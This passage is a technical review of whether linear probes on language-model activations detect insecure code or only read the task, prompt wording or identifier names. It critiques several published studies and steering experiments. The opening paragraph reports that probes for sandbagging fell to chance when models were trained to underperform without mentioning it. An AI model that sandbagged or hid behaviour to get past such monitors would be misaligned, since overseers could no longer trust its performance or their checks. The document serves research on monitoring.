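They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. For bias, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58 on these models. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, no better than guessing. The extra training changed the models as well as the text, which may account for some of the drop.

Boxo and colleagues did not study vulnerable code, and the losses they measured may be larger or smaller for it. A system prompt that tells a model to underperform is more like a request for insecure code than like an ordinary coding task, which usually doesn't mention security.

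### Swapping the prompt

A researcher can swap the prompt instead of removing it, by placing the same code after the prompt for a high-risk task and after one for a low-risk task. They can then compare the resulting change in the probe's output with the change from swapping secure code for insecure code.

In the four-scenario example, 90% of upload programs and 10% of date-formatting programs are vulnerable. The researcher puts each version of `find_user` after each of these two prompts. The code matches neither request, so the mismatch should affect both columns of scores in a similar way. These scores for two probes are invented:

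| Program | Prompt placed before it | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| insecure | save an uploaded file | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| secure | save an uploaded file | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| insecure | format a date | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| secure | format a date | −0.5 | −0.8 |

With probe A, changing the prompt from dates to uploads adds 1.8 to the insecure program's score and 2.0 to the secure one's, an average of 1.9. Changing the code from secure to insecure adds 0.6 after the upload prompt and 0.8 after the date prompt, an average of 0.7. The prompt moves the score 2.7 times as far as the flaw does. With probe B, the prompt adds 0.3 on average and the flaw adds 2.1, so the flaw moves the score seven times as far as the prompt does.

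Both probes score the insecure version higher when the prompt is the same, so comparing same-task pairs would rate the two probes equally. Only the swap shows that probe A scores secure code after the upload prompt much higher than insecure code after the date prompt.

The comparison should use the linear score w·h + b instead of the probability, because logistic regression compresses differences in score when the probability is near 0 or 1. Probe A's score gap of 0.6 after the upload prompt becomes a probability difference of 0.07, while its score gap of 0.8 after the date prompt becomes 0.20. Measured in probability, the flaw would seem to matter almost three times as much after the date prompt as after the upload prompt.

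A real test would average over many programs and many pairs of prompts, using each prompt's vulnerability rate in the training data. It should also swap prompts with similar rates, such as two high-risk ones. If these swaps move the scores as far as swapping a high-risk prompt for a low-risk one, the probe is probably reacting to the change of text. If the probe has learned which tasks are risky, its scores should rise when a riskier prompt is swapped in, and rise more when the difference in risk is larger.

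A probe's score can rightly change with the prompt, because whether code is insecure can depend on the task. MD5 is a poor way to store passwords but may be adequate for naming files in a cache, so a good probe should score the same hashing function differently after those two requests. The test should therefore use code whose security does not depend on the prompt.

In a less artificial version, both prompts contain a request for the same function but describe different surrounding projects, such as a file-sharing site and a calendar. The code then fits both prompts, but the test may miss a probe that relies on the requested function, because that stays the same.

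*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly tests probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test. Benchmark questions tend to have a distinctive format, so a probe could learn the format instead. To separate the two explanations, the study used a two-by-two set of prompts, along with rewritten versions. The probes responded overwhelmingly to benchmarks' structured format and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. Format and genre were only partly controlled, but the result shows why a swap should vary the suspected cue separately from the property of interest.

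### Changing words and names

Words in the code can still reveal the task after the prompt is removed. Experiments on malicious prompts show how strongly a probe can depend on wording, although they did not involve vulnerable code.

Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged harmless rewrites such as the question about making bread, ran several further tests. They first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On data like its training data, it was 84–100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The probes' scores of 98% or more are therefore not evidence that they detected anything deeper than vocabulary.

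Next, they asked GPT-4o to reword the harmless rewrites so the phrasing no longer followed that of the malicious prompts. The table gives the results for AdvBench, one source of malicious prompts. Every prompt in the last two columns is harmless, so accuracy there is the share the probe correctly classified as harmless.

| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
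|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The content is harmless in both of those columns, so the phrasing seems to have caused most of the false alarms. Single words also mattered. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

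The experiment did not test the probes on harmful content in new phrasing. If they missed that too, they had learned almost nothing about harm. Another experiment suggests they might miss it, because probes trained on one collection of malicious prompts caught only 0–43% of the prompts in two other collections.

Some of the rewrites were also odd. The instructions asked for harmless words that sounded similar to the harmful ones, and gave the example of turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rewording would tend to repair such phrases, so part of the recovery in the last column may come from the text being more natural.

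When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate. The models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned an easier cue, so a probe's failure does not show that the model lacks the information.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect of wording. Removing the words that best predicted malicious intent lowered its probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, but these ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, so the deletion must have introduced a new difference between the two groups. The drop is therefore good evidence that the probes relied on those words, but not a good estimate of how well they could do without them.

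#### Renaming identifiers

In code, the equivalent test is to rename the functions, variables and tables that give away the task, then run the model again. The insecure version of `find_user` might become:

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v1.execute("SELECT * FROM t1 WHERE c1 = '" + v2 + "'")
    return v1.fetchone()
```

Renaming leaves the flaw unchanged, provided the database uses the new table and column names too. The names also have to be replaced in comments and documentation, and the prompt has to be removed or made neutral. The database library defines `execute` and `fetchone`, and the query language defines `SELECT`, so those clues have to stay. Renaming can therefore hide that the program looks up users, but not that it queries a database.

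If renaming changes the score, the probe depends on the names, directly or through their effect on later activations. Whether that counts as reading the task depends on what the names meant. A variable called `escaped_name` suggests the program has already made the input safe. If the function that escapes it is in another file, the name may be the only evidence of this in the code, and renaming the variable removes information that a human reviewer would also use.

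Names such as `v1` are also unusual, and they change the program's token count, which affects mean pooling. Two more versions help separate these effects from the effect of the task. One uses natural names with the same meaning, such as `lookup_account` for `find_user`, and the other uses natural names from a different task, such as `format_date`. If the probe reads the task from names, its score should change much more with the second version. If both versions change the score equally, the cause is probably the renaming itself.

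### Erasing the scenario from the activation

Erasure leaves the text alone and removes the scenario from the activations. One method uses regression. The researcher predicts each number in the activation from the scenario and keeps only the part that the prediction misses. With scenarios as categories, the prediction is just the average activation for that scenario, so the new activation is

h′ = h − m(scenario) + m

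where m(scenario) is the scenario's average and m is the overall average. According to *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, this is the smallest change that removes all linear correlation with labels that the researcher already knows.

With a fixed linear probe, the formula subtracts the same amount from the score of every program in a scenario, so the AUROC within a scenario cannot change. The pooled AUROC can change, and it falls to exactly 0.5 for a probe whose scores depend only on the scenario.

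#### What erasure takes from a probe that reads the code

The pooled AUROC also falls for a probe that never uses the task. Suppose a probe in the four-scenario example reads only the code. A flaw adds 1 to its score, and every program's score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. The probe's AUROC is 0.84, both pooled and within each scenario.

The average score is 0.9 for upload programs, 90% of which are vulnerable, and 0.1 for date-formatting programs. Subtracting each task's average leaves vulnerable upload programs with an average score of 0.1 and vulnerable date-formatting programs with 0.9. The pooled AUROC falls to 0.71. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for evidence that the probe had been using the task.

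Subtracting the averages multiplies the gap between vulnerable and secure programs by 1 − R, where R is again the share of the label's variance that the scenario explains. In the example R is 0.4, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. If R were 0.57, as *SPLASH* suggests, the gap would shrink to 0.43. If every scenario has the same proportion of vulnerable programs, R is 0 and the gap doesn't shrink, so the data should be balanced before anything is erased.

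*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this problem for two groups. Linear erasure forces both groups to have the same average score. If the share of positive cases is β higher in one group, and being positive adds d to the score in both, erasure has to lower the scores of the group with more positive cases by βd relative to the other's. For uploads and date formatting, β is 0.8 and d is 1, so a secure upload program ends up 0.8 below a secure date-formatting program. Among programs with the same label, the score still depends on the task, but in the opposite direction.

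The effect was large in their test on chest X-rays. They trained linear probes to detect a collapsed lung and erased information about whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. Erasing the tube information lowered the probes' AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. When they instead erased only the differences between tube and no tube among images with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was 0.865.

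This variant could suit insecurity probes, because it would remove differences between scenarios separately for vulnerable and secure programs. But He and colleagues tested it only for attributes with two values, and it needs enough examples of every combination of scenario and security label. A scenario with only three secure programs would give a very noisy estimate of what to remove.

#### Erasing directions for new programs

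Subtracting a scenario's average requires knowing every program's scenario. Linear concept erasure instead uses labelled training data to find the directions that separate the scenarios, then removes those directions from any activation, labelled or not. It can remove up to one direction fewer than the number of scenarios. For the 899 tasks in *SPLASH*, the limit is 898 directions, more than a fifth of the dimensions in an activation with 4,096 numbers. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much of any drop in the probe's performance comes from deleting so much of the activation.

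The directions learned from training scenarios may also fail to separate new scenarios, so a held-out task may still be easy to recognise after those directions are erased. The researcher can check this by running the random-label control on erased activations from the held-out scenarios. For this check, the probe's training and test sets must contain different programs from the same scenarios. The eraser must not be fitted on the test programs, because a linear probe for the scenario scores 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit the eraser.

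Even successful linear erasure leaves information that a nonlinear probe can use. After He et al. erased an attribute in experiments on photographs of faces, linear classifiers recovered it on new images with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.55, but small neural networks still reached 0.86–0.90. Linear erasure is therefore a weak test of a neural-network probe.

Training a classifier to recognise the scenario and then deleting the direction it finds can remove other information too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that such a classifier tends to use any feature correlated with its target. If most upload programs are vulnerable, a classifier for uploads may partly detect the flaw, and deleting its direction would also delete evidence of the flaw.

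#### Fixed and retrained probes

If a probe's score drops after erasure without retraining, its weights relied on something in the erased directions. A probe retrained on the activations after erasure may still do well, which shows that they still contain information about the label, although the original probe may not have been using it.

In the test of prompt length described earlier, Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length and retrained the probe. The result shows that the activations contain information beyond length, but not how much the original probe relied on length. Nonlinear effects of length could also have remained, although three nonlinear models using only length predicted the label no better than logistic regression did.

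The choice of erasure method matters mainly for fixed probes. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that if two methods delete the same directions, a linear probe retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. The methods can still transform the remaining information differently, which will usually change a fixed probe's scores. Holstege and colleagues propose a method that deletes a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with the label.

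This could make the test less damaging to a fixed insecurity probe. But when most vulnerable samples come from risky tasks, the label's covariance comes partly from the task, and preserving it could keep some of the association the researcher wants to remove. Balanced scenarios largely avoid this conflict. If a fixed probe still loses much of its pooled AUROC with them, and far more than it loses when random directions are erased, it was probably relying on the task.

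## What published insecurity probes have and have not ruled out

None of the published studies covered here runs the full two-by-two test on model-written code, in which prompt-end and code-token read-outs are each scored under a random and a scenario-level split. Most control for the task in some way, usually by pairing vulnerable and secure code written for the same purpose. This rules out the simplest kind of task reading, but other explanations remain.

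### Probes on repaired functions

Yu and colleagues report 79% probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) on existing code, using SVEN's vulnerable functions and their repaired versions across nine weakness types. They trained one probe per type on about 50 to 150 samples, using the activation at the last token.

The two versions of a function do the same job, so the result is good evidence that the probes used something in the code, though not necessarily the flaw.

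Yu and colleagues drew the training and test samples at random within each weakness type, and they do not describe keeping pairs together. Separating pairs between the two sets would tend to lower the score, as it did for Melo and colleagues, while having functions from the same project in both sets would tend to raise it.

Comparing Wiryadi's probes with Yu and colleagues' gives a rough idea of how much shared projects might help. Wiryadi's were 72–77% accurate on SVEN's four Python weakness types, with whole projects held out. Yu and colleagues' 7B probes got 35 of 40 samples (88%) right on the same four types, according to the per-type results in their appendix. The gap is only weak evidence, because the margin of error with 40 samples is about 10 points either way and the two studies pooled tokens differently.

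Each test set seems to have had only ten samples, five vulnerable and five secure, because every accuracy in the appendix is a multiple of 10% and every F1 score is possible with that split. Nine such sets make 90 samples, so 79% accuracy would mean 71 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 87%. The figures for single weakness types are very weak evidence, since random guessing would get at least eight of ten samples right about one time in 18.

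The paper also contradicts itself about which probe scored 79%. In the main results, the plain linear probe scores 79% and a probe that first compresses the activations scores 76%. The appendix swaps the two figures. On 90 samples, the difference is three answers.

#### The examples in the prompt

Few-shot examples made a larger difference. Yu and colleagues preceded the function to be judged with a description of the weakness and four labelled examples from the same dataset, two vulnerable and two secure. They also tested the probe on the code alone.

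| Model | Code alone | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | 75% | 82% |

If the same examples precede every test function, they cannot reveal a function's label. They might still help unfairly if one of them is the repaired version of the function being tested. The paper does not say whether the sampling excluded this. A more ordinary explanation is that the examples direct the model toward security, so the last token carries more of the information the model has computed about the flaw.

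In either case, the 79% comes from a model that was asked to look for a named weakness, which a model writing code normally isn't. Yu and colleagues steer by applying the probes at every generated token and do not mention adding examples, so 68% is probably the better guide to how well the probes work during steering. Even 68% could be too high, because the probes were trained on complete functions and have to judge unfinished ones.

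### Probes on the model's own code

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, by Yan and Yao, comes closest to the full test among published work. They had Llama 3.1 (8B) write ten Python programs per prompt at temperature 1.0 and labelled the programs with CodeQL. They then paired secure and vulnerable programs for five weakness types.

For their probes, Yan and Yao used 4,260 pairs of programs, with both programs in a pair coming from the same ordinary prompt. Some of their other prompts asked for a vulnerability, which would have put the label in the prompt, but they used programs from those prompts only in a separate experiment on the model's components. They used a separate probe for each layer and weakness type, and each probe took the average activation over the response as input. The best layers reached 71–87% validation accuracy, depending on the weakness.

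In this design, both programs in a pair share a prompt, so a prompt-end probe would be 50% accurate under either split. Half of the two-by-two test is therefore known without further training, and the 71–87% accuracy has to come from the code. The code-token score on new tasks is still missing.

#### What can cross the split

Yan and Yao split the pairs 80/20 into training and validation sets, and they do not mention keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same set. If pairs from one prompt are in both sets, a probe could learn a pattern that holds only for that prompt and still classify its validation programs correctly. For example, if the secure programs for one prompt mostly import a particular library, the probe can use that library to classify the validation programs for the same prompt.

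A more serious leak is possible if one program belongs to several pairs. Five secure and five vulnerable programs can form 25 pairs, with each program in five of them. If the dataset used all 25 pairs and split them at random, over 99% of the validation programs would also appear in the training set with the same label. The probe could then score well by memorising programs. The paper describes removing duplicate programs but does not say whether a program can appear in more than one pair.

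The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because Yan and Yao used the validation set to choose the layer and decide when to stop training. They report no probe accuracy on a separate test set.

#### Two approaches to one request

Two programs written from the same prompt may do different things. When GPT-4.1 sorted the pairs by how much the programs differed, only 6–9% of the pairs for each weakness differed by a single focused edit, and 22–50% were substantial rewrites.

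In one example, the requested code lets a customer submit a product review. The vulnerable program writes the review to a file, and the secure one stores it in a database. A probe can separate the two by telling file handling from database code, without representing the flaw. If programs that handle files are usually the ones that CodeQL flags for path traversal, this cue will work on many pairs. Using it is much like reading the task, except that the difference between file and database arises during generation, after the prompt has ended.

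Mean pooling gives such a cue more weight than a flaw that covers only a few tokens. Testing the probes on the pairs that differ by a single focused edit would help, but the published percentages imply about 110 such pairs for path traversal and only 24 for code injection.

### Probes that predict something else

Two further studies are easy to cite as evidence about insecurity probes, although their probes have other jobs.

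Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, describes a preprint called *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, which claims that a model has the security knowledge it needs but does not use it when writing code. Information about the risk is present from the early layers, but at the last layer the pressure to produce fluent code in the right format overrides that information. The repair uses one steering vector for each type of vulnerability and cuts insecure code by up to 74%.

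There is one vector for each weakness type, and a probe at layer 16 chooses which to use, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. But choosing between types is a different problem from telling secure code from insecure code. Melo and colleagues' probes identified weakness types far better than they separated vulnerable from secure functions. If every database prompt in a test set can lead only to SQL injection and every file prompt only to path traversal, a selector can always choose correctly from the request alone.

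Reading the task may be enough for this selector. If the SQL vector does not harm code that would have been secure anyway, the system can apply it to every database request. But the 95% figure is not evidence that the model recognises its own flaws. Showing that would require giving the selector a "no flaw" answer and testing it on secure and insecure programs written for the same request.

The evidence that the model already has information about the flaw needs a similar control. Sandoval writes that a model which produces a vulnerability will often name it when prompted. This supports the claim only if the model does not also report vulnerabilities in secure code, and Sandoval's account includes no false-alarm rate. When Yu and colleagues prompted CodeLlama (7B) about out-of-bounds writes, it labelled 100% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable but only 2% of the secure ones secure.

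Sandoval leaves open whether the single-layer explanation holds across models, and other work gives reason for caution. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that cues to vulnerability can be spread over many layers and become harder to detect near the output. Yan and Yao's best probes were at layers 9 to 11 of 32 for four of the weakness types, but at the last layer for missing certificate checks. Yu and colleagues, however, got their best steering results from the last block. The studies used different models and methods, so the disagreement does not refute any of them.

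*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) studies vulnerability detection, but what it calls linear probes predict two measures of a function's structure, not whether the function is vulnerable. The measures are cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, and Halstead difficulty, which reflects how varied its operands are. The researchers use the layer where these measures are easiest to predict to decide how many layers they can remove before fine-tuning a model. They kept 5 of Gemma's 18 layers.

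The headline accuracy of 86.9% is for the fine-tuned models, which classified C and C++ functions by weakness type. The functions came from three existing collections and were split 80/20 at random. The design does not hold the task constant, and functions with different weaknesses often perform different tasks, so recognising the task could account for part of the accuracy.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also report F1 scores of 95% or more for detecting vulnerable code, but these scores depend heavily on how many of the test functions are vulnerable. The published results for the uncompressed Gemma on the DiverseVul collection cover 8,675 vulnerable functions and 1,000 with no listed weakness. Gemma assigned a weakness to 455 of the 1,000. Its F1 works out to 96.0%, compared with 94.5% for calling every function vulnerable.

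### Does successful steering answer the objection?

A direction that makes a model's code more secure when added to its activations may not detect insecurity when used as a probe. The post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* describes an implicit norm of extracting a direction, steering with it and treating the matter as settled. It argues that detecting and steering are separate tasks, and that success at detecting is no evidence of control. A little algebra shows that success at steering is also no evidence of detection.

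Let v be the direction and v·h a program's score, with a higher score meaning more secure. Steering with strength α replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

v·(h + αv) = v·h + α|v|²

Adding a steering vector at a layer changes every program's score there by the same amount, so the order of the scores stays the same at that layer. Suppose a secure user lookup scores 1 and an insecure one scores 0, while a secure date formatter scores 4 and an insecure one scores 3. The insecure date formatter outscores the secure lookup, so the direction is a poor detector of insecurity across tasks. Steering could still work well for both tasks if a higher score causes the later layers to produce safer code.

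A change can make a model write more secure code without representing security. Sternfeld and colleagues found a prompt in which altering the example value "aBc123" made Qwen3-Coder add an `isalnum` check it had left out. That edit would not be useful for detecting flaws in finished code.

Yan and Yao's second steering vector is a similar case. They built it from pairs of correct and incorrect programs, all of which CodeQL had labelled secure, so the programs in each pair differed in whether they worked. For unsafe deserialisation, the security vector alone reduced the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 19.6%. Adding the correctness vector, with the security vector at the same strength, reduced it to zero. For cross-site scripting, adding the correctness vector reduced the rate from 17.6% to 3.9%. The correctness vector did not help with every weakness, and each test had only 51 questions,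 but a direction fitted without vulnerable code evidently influenced how often the model wrote some kinds of flaw.

#### Good probes that steer badly

The same study shows that a direction that detects insecurity well can still work badly for steering. At each layer, Yan and Yao compared steering with the probe's weights to steering with the average difference between secure and vulnerable activations, using the same strength for both. The table gives the vulnerability rates for Llama 3.1.

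| Weakness | No steering | Probe weights | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 32.9% | 28.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 58.8% | 39.2% |

The probe weights helped substantially only with cross-site scripting, and the rate rose for two weaknesses. These results used the settings that worked best for the average difference, so the probe weights might do better with settings tuned for them.

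Yan and Yao also examined attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. They switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how each affected the model's preference for secure code. The correlation between a head's probe rank and its effect was close to zero for every weakness. The correlation might be stronger across all 1,024 heads than within this top quarter, but steering also worked better with heads chosen by their measured effect. It cut the vulnerability rate by an average of 21 points, compared with 9 points for heads chosen by probe accuracy.

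*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests one reason why a probe can detect a concept that steering fails to control. A layer can contain information in a form that the model's output step does not use. In Gemma 2 (2B), a nonlinear probe identified one family of concepts with over 90% accuracy at layer 5, but applying the model's output step to its intermediate activations identified none of them until layer 18. These were simple concepts with two possible answers, not software flaws, but the argument does not depend on the subject. So a probe may still be a good detector when steering fails.

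#### What steering can show

If the steered code must still do the requested job, as Wendlinger and colleagues required, steering provides evidence that the direction does more than move the model away from risky tasks. Yan and Yao tested the vectors on a different benchmark from the ones that supplied their training pairs. With both vectors, the share of programs for deserialisation tasks that passed the benchmark's unit tests rose from 62.7% to 88.2%, so the model had not simply abandoned those tasks.

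Measuring only whether code is secure can be misleading. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) steers models towards safer use of cryptographic functions and reports how much of the resulting code is secure, valid, or both. In one of eight categories for a Llama model, the share of secure programs rose from 55.2% to 67.3%, but the share that was both secure and valid stayed at about 43%. Across all eight categories, the average share that was both rose from about 44% to 52%, so most of the overall security gain was in programs that were also valid.

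Another useful check is to subtract the vector, which should make the code less secure if the direction represents security. Yu and colleagues tried this with the vectors from their probes. On the 7B model, the share of secure programs rose from 76.8% to 80.4%, compared with 84.3% when they added the vectors. They suspect that the vectors for different weaknesses partly cancelled out because they subtracted all of them at once. Cancellation would better explain a weak effect than a rise in security, although the rise could be due to chance. They report no comparison with random vectors, which would show how much any disturbance of the same size changes the result.

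The results for different model sizes also give little support to a link between detection and steering. The 14B model had the most accurate probes, but the best steering method raised its share of secure programs by only 0.7 percentage points. That share started at 87.8%, so the 14B model had less room to improve than the 7B model.

One of Yu and colleagues' comparisons does involve the probe as a detector. Applying the correction at every token, instead of only when the probe signals a risk, lowered the secure share from 84.3% to 81.7% and the share of solved HumanEval problems from 82.0% to 77.0%. The probe's signal may have come at the right tokens, or the model may work better with fewer corrections. Applying the correction equally often but at random tokens would separate these explanations. A second control could apply it throughout every task with a high past vulnerability rate, to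 test whether the probe adds any information beyond which task was requested.

The most direct way to test a steering direction as a detector is to use it, without steering, to score finished programs from new tasks and then compute the AUROC within each prompt.

### The studies side by side

The last column covers task reading first and then the main alternative.

| Study | Code | Read-out | Unit of the split | Shared task | Headline result | What could still explain it |
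|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | fixed functions, nine weakness types | last token | sample, at random | yes | 79% accuracy | little task reading; features of fixes or shared projects |
| Yan and Yao | model-written Python | mean over the response | pair, at random | yes, same prompt | 71–87% accuracy | not the prompt; the approach a program takes, or cues from prompts seen in training |
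| Sandoval | not described in the post | layer 16 | not described in the post | not described in the post | about 95% accuracy at choosing a vector | possibly all of it, since the task suggests the weakness type |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | fixed C and C++ functions | after each layer | sample, at random | no | 86.9% accuracy, from fine-tuned models | part of the fine-tuned score; the probes do not predict vulnerability |
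| Sternfeld and colleagues | model-written, five languages | end of the prompt | edited prompt, at random | yes, with small edits | mean AUC about 0.70 | not the topic; the wording of the prompt, since there is no code to read |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | fixed, synthetic snippets | answer letter, then code tokens | no detection score on held-out code | yes, when building the vector | 0.9 to 7.5 points more working, secure code | the clusters of vulnerability types, which may be clusters of tasks |
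| Wiryadi | fixed Python functions | highest token or window | project, then weakness type | yes | 61–67% of pairs in the right order on new types | no task reading; features of fixes |
| Melo and colleagues | fixed C functions | mean or last token | pair | yes | 87–88% of pairs in the right order, AUROC up to 0.648 | no task reading in the pair result; length or other effects of editing |
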